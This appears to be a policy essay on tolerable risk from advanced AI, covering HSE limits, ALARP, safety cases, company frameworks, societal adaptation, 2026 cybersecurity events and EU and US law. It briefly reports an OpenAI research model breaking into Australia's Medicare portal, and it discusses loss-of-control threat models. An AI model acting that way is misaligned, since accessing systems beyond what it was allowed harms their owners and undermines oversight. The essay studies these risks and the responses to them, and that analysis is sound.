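Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is also each person's individual risk, since the event would kill everyone. This is ten times the British limit for members of the public and equal to the limit for workers. The chance over ten years would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent to come within the public limit, and to about 0.001 per cent to be broadly acceptable.

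This calculation treats each person as British rules treat someone who lives beside a chemical plant, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations or on whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Anyone who believes the 1 per cent figure therefore can't call the risk tolerable under those rules, unless there are exceptional reasons of the kind HSE allows for.

The criterion for accidents with many deaths gives a much stranger answer. On HSE's line, the yearly frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is always 0.01. For eight billion deaths, the highest tolerable frequency is

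0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125,

or 1 in 800 billion a year. The universe is only about 14 billion years old. The imagined risk of 1 in 1,000 would exceed this limit 800 million times over.

Extending the line this far has no official standing. HSE drew it for single industrial sites and has withdrawn even that guidance. No test could distinguish a risk of 1 in 800 billion from one of 1 in 800 million. American aviation has a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, but engineers can test an aircraft's parts and calculate how often several will fail together. They have no equivalent method for an AI model. The line also allows 0.01 expected deaths a year whatever the size of the accident, which is sensible for one factory but odd for a technology that much of the world uses.

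The limit on individual risk transfers better, but it isn't enough on its own. If AI had a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people, the average person's risk would be only 1 in 800,000, close to the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. Few people would accept such a chance of catastrophe. Catastrophes short of extinction therefore need a separate limit, and existing practice offers a wide choice. The Swiss and transport figures below come from a survey of industries that Koessler and colleagues cite, and the AI figure is one Buhl and colleagues made up to show what a safety case might contain.

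| Limit | Yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people that counts as intolerable |
|---|---|
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's line for one major industrial site | 1 in 100,000 |
| Illustrative safety case for an AI model | 1 in 10 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion |

Some of this spread makes sense, because a limit should be stricter when it covers a smaller part of the total danger. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, which together come close to the single limit of 100 in a million that replaced them. But the spread means nobody can just look up the right figure for AI.

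### Probabilities that nobody can estimate

Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating risk as the main argument against risk thresholds. AI has caused few serious accidents to learn from, and experts don't understand well why models fail. The knowledge needed for an estimate is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. A company that must stay below a limit also has a motive to produce a low estimate.

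One proposed remedy is to split a disaster into steps and ask different experts about each. For a biological attack, one group would estimate how much a model helps with choosing an agent, another how much it helps with acquiring it, and so on up to release. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the result, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If an attack has five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the combined figure could be wrong by a factor of 32 in either direction.

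In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) expect numerical limits to work best for cyberattacks, because organisations already report them and small attacks will probably come before large ones. Data on attacks on clinics, for example, could help experts estimate the risk to a power grid. There is no such record for loss of control. For risks like that, Caputo and colleagues would have companies describe representative scenarios in words and say how serious each one is, because a highly uncertain number may mislead more than it informs.

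In their Oxford-led review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) share the worry about false precision. They note some progress, as researchers have built models of nine kinds of cyberattack that combine estimates for each step into an overall risk. But there is still no agreed way to combine laboratory tests, incident reports and expert judgement into one estimate.

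These difficulties are a good reason not to let a single number decide whether a model is released, but a weaker reason to have no limit, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes it down. A limit chosen in advance at least stops the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. A rough limit can also settle the clearer cases. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000, they differ by a factor of 20, but all exceed the British limit of 1 in 10,000.

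### Harm without an upper bound

If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a tiny reduction in its probability has infinite value, and no cost could be grossly disproportionate to it. Under ALARP, the developer would then have to take every conceivable precaution.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notice the problem and propose ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) as the answer, because it does not require a developer to reduce risk at any cost. This answer is incomplete, since the test compares a risk with the cost of reducing it and breaks down if either is infinite.

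It works again once someone gives the loss a finite value. HSE's figure of £2,264,000 for a death, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about £18,000 trillion. This stretches the figure well beyond its purpose, but it shows how the test would behave:

| Cut in the yearly chance of extinction | Value of the benefit per year | Highest yearly spending with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | £18 million | £181 million |
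| 1 in 1 million | £18 billion | £181 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | £18 trillion | £181 trillion |

A developer could reasonably refuse to spend £1 billion a year on a precaution that achieved only the smallest of these reductions. The largest would justify spending more than the world produces in a year, which in effect means the activity should stop. British rules lead to the same conclusion more simply, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 to the public is already in the unacceptable zone.

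Some philosophers would object that the table leaves out everyone who might have lived later. Including them would raise the values enormously, perhaps without limit. But infinite values don't consistently favour caution. A precaution that delayed AI might also delay a defence against a future plague. If that delay had even a tiny chance of leading to extinction, the precaution would have infinite expected harm as well as infinite expected benefit. To reach an answer, regulators need finite values, and they will have to defend the ones they choose.

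### Each developer points to the others

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. It is often the right thing to measure, because withholding one model protects hardly anyone if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but they want the increase expressed in absolute numbers. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

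The trouble is the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds a yearly 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, and the risks add up. Each company can call its own contribution small, but together they add 1 in 10,000. If the models are substitutes, the second company can claim to add no risk because the first company's model is already available. The next generation of models is then compared with a higher baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues liken this gradual increase in risk to boiling a frog.

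Companies can fairly object that, under fixed limits, a developer that holds back while its rivals go ahead may lose its customers and leave the public no safer. This is a reason to bind all companies at once. A regulator could set the baseline at a fixed date, cap the total increase in risk and divide the allowance among developers, much as the FAA's single limit covers every hazard from a launch. No company could do this alone. Caputo and colleagues make the related point that debate has concentrated on each company's procedures, while society bears their combined risk.

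One country's cap on total risk would still not cover developers elsewhere, and downloadable models would permanently use up part of the allowance. Even so, the total is what matters to a non-user, because it makes no difference to her which company trained the model that harmed her.

### Lives lost to caution

Limits on AI can lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year pause would postpone treatments that could have saved 1 per cent of them, or 600,000 people. Counting only lives, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 13,000. That is close to the British limit of 1 in 10,000. At that limit, the expected loss from extinction is 800,000 lives, so for risks much below it, people who oppose a pause might well have the better argument. At 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is eight million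 lives, and they would need to show much larger benefits from continuing development.

The calculation overstates the case for a pause, which may only postpone the danger unless developers use the time to make their models safer. It also overstates the opponents' case, because most precautions, such as filters against cyberattacks, are not pauses and need not delay any cure.

Regulators have ways to weigh benefits against risks, but none fits AI well. Shipping regulators used aviation as a reference to decide how much benefit should accompany each expected death, and measured that benefit by company revenues. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenues would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should be part of the comparison but think nobody can yet measure them well enough. People who distrust estimates of AI's dangers should be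 just as wary of estimates of the cures it might produce, especially when both come from the company that wants to sell the model.

This objection does expose a flaw in applying ALARP to AI without changes. A factor of 10 makes sense when a precaution costs the company money, but when a precaution delays a cure, the same factor would treat a patient who dies waiting as worth a tenth of a person whom AI kills. Few people who think killing is worse than failing to save would say it is ten times worse. A fair test would keep the large factor for money and use a factor much closer to 1 for lives.

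### Making the developer prove its case

With a safety case, the developer has to prove that a model is safe enough, so uncertainty counts against release. If experts' estimates of the risk range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a regulator who had to prove danger would probably fail. A developer that had to prove the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would also fail, and the model would stay unreleased until there was better evidence or better safeguards. For AI, the burden of proof would affect who bears the consequences of uncertainty more than any particular risk limit would.

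In the three stages Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the argument, someone independent reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The easiest argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe however hard anyone tried to make it. That argument gets weaker with every generation of models, and the hacker Fagerland watched has already refuted it for attacks on small organisations. Once it fails, a developer must show either that its safeguards hold or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm, and nobody yet knows how to show the second reliably.

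Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. AI researchers tend to check whether a finished model passes its tests just before release, whereas aircraft safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout the design as well as on testing. Feakins and colleagues would have the developer first look for hazards it can eliminate, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and then reduce the hazards that remain. A named person would use ALARP to judge when the developer could stop, and would record and accept whatever risk was left.

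Starting early also matters because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A safety case that covered only public release would not have applied to the OpenAI research model that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

Ziosi and colleagues also doubt whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast, since no argument can rule out dangers that its writers never thought of. The Nimrod disaster showed that a safety case can miss dangers even in a familiar aircraft. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore helps only if the reviewer has the skill, access and authority to reject the developer's case.

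### What experts want and what companies have promised

Experts seem to favour something like the British approach, as long as it isn't automatic. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

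| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| The lack of reliable ways to estimate risk is a problem | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Below that level, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
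| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents preferred panels that bring together governments, companies, researchers and the people affected. Those from the private sector were less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.3 for everyone else. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and its questions may have implied that they were, so it is better evidence of what kind of threshold experts want than of whether they want one.

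The companies' own promises fall well short of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the newness of the subject does not fully explain the low scores.

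Acceptable risk was among the weakest areas. No company combined a severity of harm with a probability, so none had a risk threshold in the full sense. None gave a firm number for how well its safeguards must work either, such as the share of attempts to get round them that may succeed. The policies of the five leading developers, in the 2025 versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, compare as follows:

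| Developer | Harm it describes as intolerable | Comparison with rivals | If safeguards prove inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm, without figures | Might require less of itself if a rival lacks equivalent safeguards | Pause training of more capable models |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Allows for marginal risk | Halt development at the highest capability level |
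| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | Allows for marginal risk | No clear commitment to stop |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | Counts only what its model would "uniquely enable" | Stop development |
| xAI | From misuse, over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None noted | May temporarily shut the system down |

xAI's figure shows what is missing. On HSE's line, an accident that kills 100 people is tolerable at up to 1 in 10,000 a year. xAI names the deaths but not the frequency, so nobody could say whether it had kept within its limit until the deaths occurred.

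The scores measure what companies have published, and a company may do better or worse in practice. The assessors work for SaferAI, a campaigning research group that helped the Emirati company G42 write its policy, which came third of the 12. They also chose a demanding benchmark deliberately. But readers can largely judge the policies from the passages quoted in the assessment, and some promises have become weaker. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published after the company's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, left them out. Google DeepMind's third version introduced the comparison with competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. DeepSeek had published no such policy.

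### What the European code requires

The code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025 goes further than the Seoul promises. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety applies to the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk".

A company that signs must decide in advance how it will judge whether each such risk is acceptable. It normally defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, and it may add estimates of probability and harm. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has already reached. The company must then leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after testing, the tests missed something, or users defeat the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with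 that margin included, and it must give the EU's AI Office its reasons. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

The safety margin is the code's best way of handling uncertain estimates, since it makes doubt count against release. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers' policies often left the margin out. Under the code, developers may also give estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". This is sensible for risks that nobody can quantify, but it makes companies harder to compare.

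Above all, the European code contains no figure for how much risk is tolerable. HSE sets the upper limit for a chemical company, but under the code an AI developer chooses its own limit and also supplies the evidence that its model meets it. The AI Office can question the choice, but two companies could still apply different limits to equally dangerous models, so one could release its model while the other held back.

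## The case for making society adapt

A limit on risk binds only the developers a regulator can reach. If others later build equally capable models, a clinic that hasn't prepared in the meantime will be no safer than before. Some researchers therefore want governments to do much more to prepare society for dangerous models, whether or not governments also restrict those models.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm AI is likely to do without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. The paper compares this with climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others, such as sea walls, limit the damage, and it calls for both kinds of measure for AI.

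Adaptation in this sense can require work from users, the state, other companies or the people exposed, so an argument for it is not automatically an argument for burdening non-users. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of the fall in British pedestrian deaths, which they credit partly to safety campaigns and partly to speed limits, a rule on the technology rather than on pedestrians.

### Why limits on developers may not last

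AI capabilities become cheaper to develop over time. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues report that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required by 2024.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, distinguishes between controlling the frontier of AI and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. The frontier gets more expensive to reach every year, while a fixed ability gets cheaper. Toner says an AI system that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Terrorists need only the fixed ability, so a rule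 that kept it from them would have to cover more and more people. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders also can't detect misuse when the model runs on the user's own hardware, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out. Keeping the weights secret can also fail, as it did when Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began offering it to researchers on request.

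Limits on developers may also concentrate power in the government. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. Their main answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In a 2026 essay for the institute that develops this argument, they contend that a government that seriously tried to stop a capability from spreading would have to license models, restrict downloadable ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects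 online banking.

Recent events give this worry some support. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to a secret regulatory regime, though the article broadly supports it. The public can hardly challenge decisions it doesn't know about. But if the report is right, a government can slow a few leading developers without licensing every researcher, so the choice is less stark than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest.

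Adaptation is attractive mainly because many defences work against any attacker. A backup restores a clinic's records whether a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent destroyed them. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had neglected its other defences would be in serious trouble.

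These arguments are persuasive about misuse over several years. They show that restrictions on a given capability will probably become less effective over time, but the delay could still be valuable, depending on what people do with the time.

### From avoiding an attack to recovering from one

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

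Suppose a criminal plans to use AI to write convincing emails that trick the clinic's staff into giving him access. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by keeping staff contact details private or by making prosecution likely. Defence assumes that the emails arrive and tries to make them fail, through training or by limiting who can open sensitive records. Remedy assumes that he gets in and limits the damage. Much of this work can be done either once for everybody or separately by each possible victim:

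| Stage | What the state or a large company can do for everyone | What each clinic must do for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Prosecute hackers across borders | Keep staff contact details off its website |
| Defence | Repair flaws in widely used software, share warnings | Install updates, train staff to recognise fake emails |
| Remedy | Compensate victims, rehearse restarting the power grid | Keep backups, plan for a day without computers |

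Most of the shared measures are what Baker and Haddon called passive protection, because they require little or no action from the clinic's staff. Toner's suggestions are also largely passive, and include disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many viruses. Some would burden companies that neither build AI nor face unusual danger from it. Firms that make DNA to order, for example, would have to screen their customers' orders. The clinic's own tasks are more like the gloves and respirators that safety engineers rank last.

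Adapting takes time. Toner calls the time available the adaptation buffer. It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available. Suppose downloadable models will have such an ability 14 months after experts foresee it. If hospitals' software suppliers need 18 months to prepare, the hospitals will be exposed for four months. Foreseeing the danger two months earlier and delaying the downloadable models by two months would close the gap.

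Adaptation therefore depends partly on restraint by developers. Toner supports limited delays to give society time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users first. They disagree with people who favour stricter controls mainly about how long a delay is achievable and what its drawbacks would be.

### What happened to software in 2026

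The first large test of these ideas has been in software security, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to create an adaptation buffer. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI announced in September that it would at first reserve the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

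Defenders found flaws much faster than they repaired them. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release in July.

Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's records of about 26,000 findings. Maintainers, the people responsible for the affected code, had fixed 202 of them, or 0.8 per cent. Only 9.8 per cent had reached a maintainer, so most of the backlog was waiting for somebody to check and report it. Maintainers were also slow after that, and had fixed about 9 per cent of the reported findings that were either still open or resolved. Some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

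The figures are uncertain because some of the unchecked findings may be trivial or wrong, and maintainers may have repaired others without telling Anthropic. Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company withheld the details needed to understand why so few repairs had followed. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, attackers may have been less far behind than Anthropic implied.

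It is less clear whether attackers have gained more than defenders. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 1 per cent of AI-discovered flaws were known to have led to real attacks by July, which supports the case for adaptation. But *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts Google's figure for the growth in exploitations at almost 100 per cent. Both findings can be true, because a small share of a much larger number of flaws can still mean more attacks.

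#### Repairs that break things

Hurried repairs can themselves do damage. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the FAA and the NSA within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, directly linked one of them to hurried repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had failed to restart after repairs to PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws being repaired. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance.

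The case is weaker for the other outages. Microsoft partly blamed a defect in a network fix but didn't explain the fix's purpose, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Hendrix and Faler, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, include the FAA's outage among those that suggest the rush to repair flaws is itself causing outages. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe the fault, which grounded flights for more than four hours, only as a malfunction in the FAA's network. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any connection between the outages.

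A hospital now has to choose between installing a patch quickly, which might stop its systems, and testing it first, which leaves them open to attack for longer. Anthropic explains that researchers usually disclose a software flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update. A large bank can test and install a patch within 45 days, but a clinic whose computer contractor visits every three months may not hear of the patch until the flaw is public.

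### Who should pay to repair old flaws

Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. A small clinic can't hire contractors on that scale. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also welcomed AI as a way to fix weaknesses that had "accumulated for years", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

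The flaws are indeed old, and AI developers did not write most of the faulty code. But an old flaw can become much more dangerous when it becomes easier to find. Suppose a repair costs $50,000 and would prevent an attack that does $10 million of damage:

| | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only a rare expert can find the flaw | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Cheap AI agents can find it | 1 in 20 | $500,000 |

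Under Learned Hand's formula, the software maker could reasonably have left the flaw alone in the first case, even over ten years, but it would be negligent to wait in the second. The maker created the flaw, but nearly all of the present danger comes from the spread of AI, so each company has some grounds to blame the other.

Software makers should usually repair their own products, because one repair protects all their customers and the makers were paid for the product. This reasoning doesn't apply to volunteers who gave their code away, often to companies far richer than they are. It would be fairer for those companies and the AI developers to pay for the repairs.

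But charging an AI developer for each flaw it reported would discourage it from looking for flaws. A charge on releasing models with strong hacking abilities would avoid this problem, and could pay for maintainers' time and small hospitals' defences. Foreign developers of downloadable models would not pay it, so software makers or taxpayers would still bear some of the cost.

### Weaknesses in encryption

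Some flaws have no maker who can be held responsible. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and that they had reported them to the US government. They also said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected.

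In several ways this is a best case for adaptation. Defenders apparently found the weaknesses first, and a replacement already exists. In a comment that Willison (2026) published in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world was already changing its encryption. AI has therefore mostly brought an expense forward. If a hospital spends $1 million on new systems now instead of in five years, it loses about $180,000 at 4 per cent interest, plus any extra cost of rushing.

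Both the government and the companies combined adaptation with restriction. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They still restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their models.

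The companies with the most knowledge also have the best chance of adapting. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Soghoian (2026) objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government has not told the public which encryption is weak, and believes that the experts who know are sworn to secrecy. Matishak and Martin (2026) explain in *Feds* that the NSA's detailed guidance is mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. Secrecy is defensible, since details might help attackers, but it leaves the clinic unable to decide which systems to replace first, so it has to trust its suppliers to know.

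### From the 2023 strategy to current American policy

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 argued that individuals, small businesses and local governments carried too much of the burden of cybersecurity, and that this burden should move to the organisations best able to reduce risk for everyone. The administration wanted Congress to make software makers liable for insecure products and to stop those with market power from using contracts to escape liability. Companies that followed secure development practices would have some protection from lawsuits, and volunteers who wrote open-source components would not be liable. This was close to Calabresi's idea of placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

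Congress never passed such a law. In January 2025, President Biden tried a narrower approach, an order that would have required the government's software suppliers to submit evidence of secure practices. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June 2025. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, his administration promised to streamline regulation and reduce the cost of compliance.

Current policy still places responsibility on large companies, but mostly by encouragement. In a joint statement of December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other federal offices said that leading companies "have the responsibility to provide safe, secure, and resilient services". The offices promised to help the companies meet their obligations and to bring AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers together. That could protect many small customers, because one cloud provider can upgrade thousands of them. But the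 statement gives a clinic no new right against a supplier that does nothing.

Other official advice is aimed at the organisations at risk. A June 2026 statement from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told boards and executives to make sure that their defences work under pressure. The threat was months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The advice is sensible for a bank, but a clinic's board may agree with it and still have no money to act on it.

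### Harms that preparation can't handle

Some dangers may arrive too quickly for society to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expected in 2025 that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't refute the forecast, which was about adoption. However, attackers don't have to adopt technology as slowly as hospitals do, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their later essay. Slow adoption reassures people about their jobs, but it is bad for a clinic that has to replace its software to keep attackers out.

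Toner acknowledges the same problem, writing "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new threats were to arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Toner still thinks using the buffer well is a better plan than trying to deny access indefinitely.

Other harms may be too large to repair afterward. Compensation and recovery plans would do little after an engineered pandemic had killed millions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene before anyone makes a weapon. This is a good reply, and such interventions would also help against attackers who never used AI. But one of them, screening DNA orders, works only if nearly every supplier takes part. Kapoor and Narayanan distrust this kind of chokepoint when governments apply it to AI models.

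The theory applies least well to loss of control. Toner excludes it because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual version, in which institutions hand important decisions to AI systems. Their defences include human approval for the most serious decisions and protection for whistleblowers, and their remedies include removing harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. They also list research to make AI systems act as people wish, but that changes the AI, so by their own definition it is hardly adaptation.

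Even where adaptation would work, poorer organisations may not be able to afford it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, and they want public investment in testing their systems and rewarding people who report flaws. They also admit that the American government is bad at this and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming, so these organisations may be left with only their own defences.

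They answer that restrictions on models would only briefly protect a government that neglected resilience. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so the government would soon face the same attacks unprepared. They also think governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking whatever happens with AI. The first point is strong for hacking, where downloadable models are already useful to attackers. It is weaker for abilities that only the newest models have, because even a few months might give a supplier time to finish a repair.

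Kapoor and Narayanan also object that restricting AI companies burdens people who are not directly responsible for the attacks. That is true, but the clinic is not responsible either, and it earns nothing from selling the model. They also favour resilience because it imposes no costs on AI companies. To a non-user, this is the least persuasive part of their case, but the rest of the case doesn't depend on it, because developers could help pay for everyone else's defences.

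## What AI law and practice now ask of each party

AI developers do not yet have to help pay for a small clinic's defences. The laws on their most capable models mostly require them to study the dangers, reduce some of them and report to a government. None of these laws compensates non-users who are hurt, so whether they are paid still depends on the liability law described earlier.

### Safety law in Europe and the United States

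The European Union, California and New York all decide which developers have the heaviest duties based on how much computing was used to train their models. The EU has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, whatever model they run on. The US federal government has relied on developers to act voluntarily.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from | Highest fine | Must anyone reduce the risk? |
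|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or designated by the Commission | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, but to no stated level |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Sensitive uses such as hiring and grading, and AI in some regulated products | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, as far as technically feasible |
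| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Only as far as the developer has promised |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only as far as the developer has promised |
| US federal framework | Developers that choose to take part | Due by August 2026 | None | No |

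The EU's duties for the most capable models come closest to a general duty to protect non-users. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU presumes that a model above the computing threshold poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can designate other models too. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of such models to "assess and mitigate" these risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also test the model by deliberately trying to make it do harm.

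A developer that honestly disclosed a serious danger but did nothing to reduce it would break the law, because the Act requires developers to mitigate such risks. But the Act does not specify how far the risk must fall, and the code of practice lets the developer decide. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order changes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can also fine a developer for careless or deliberate breaches. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the highest fine would be €1.5 billion.

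The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. These duties might therefore not apply if a research model broke into a European agency, as OpenAI's did with Australia's Medicare portal. But Article 55 also mentions risks that arise from a model's development, so a court could decide otherwise.

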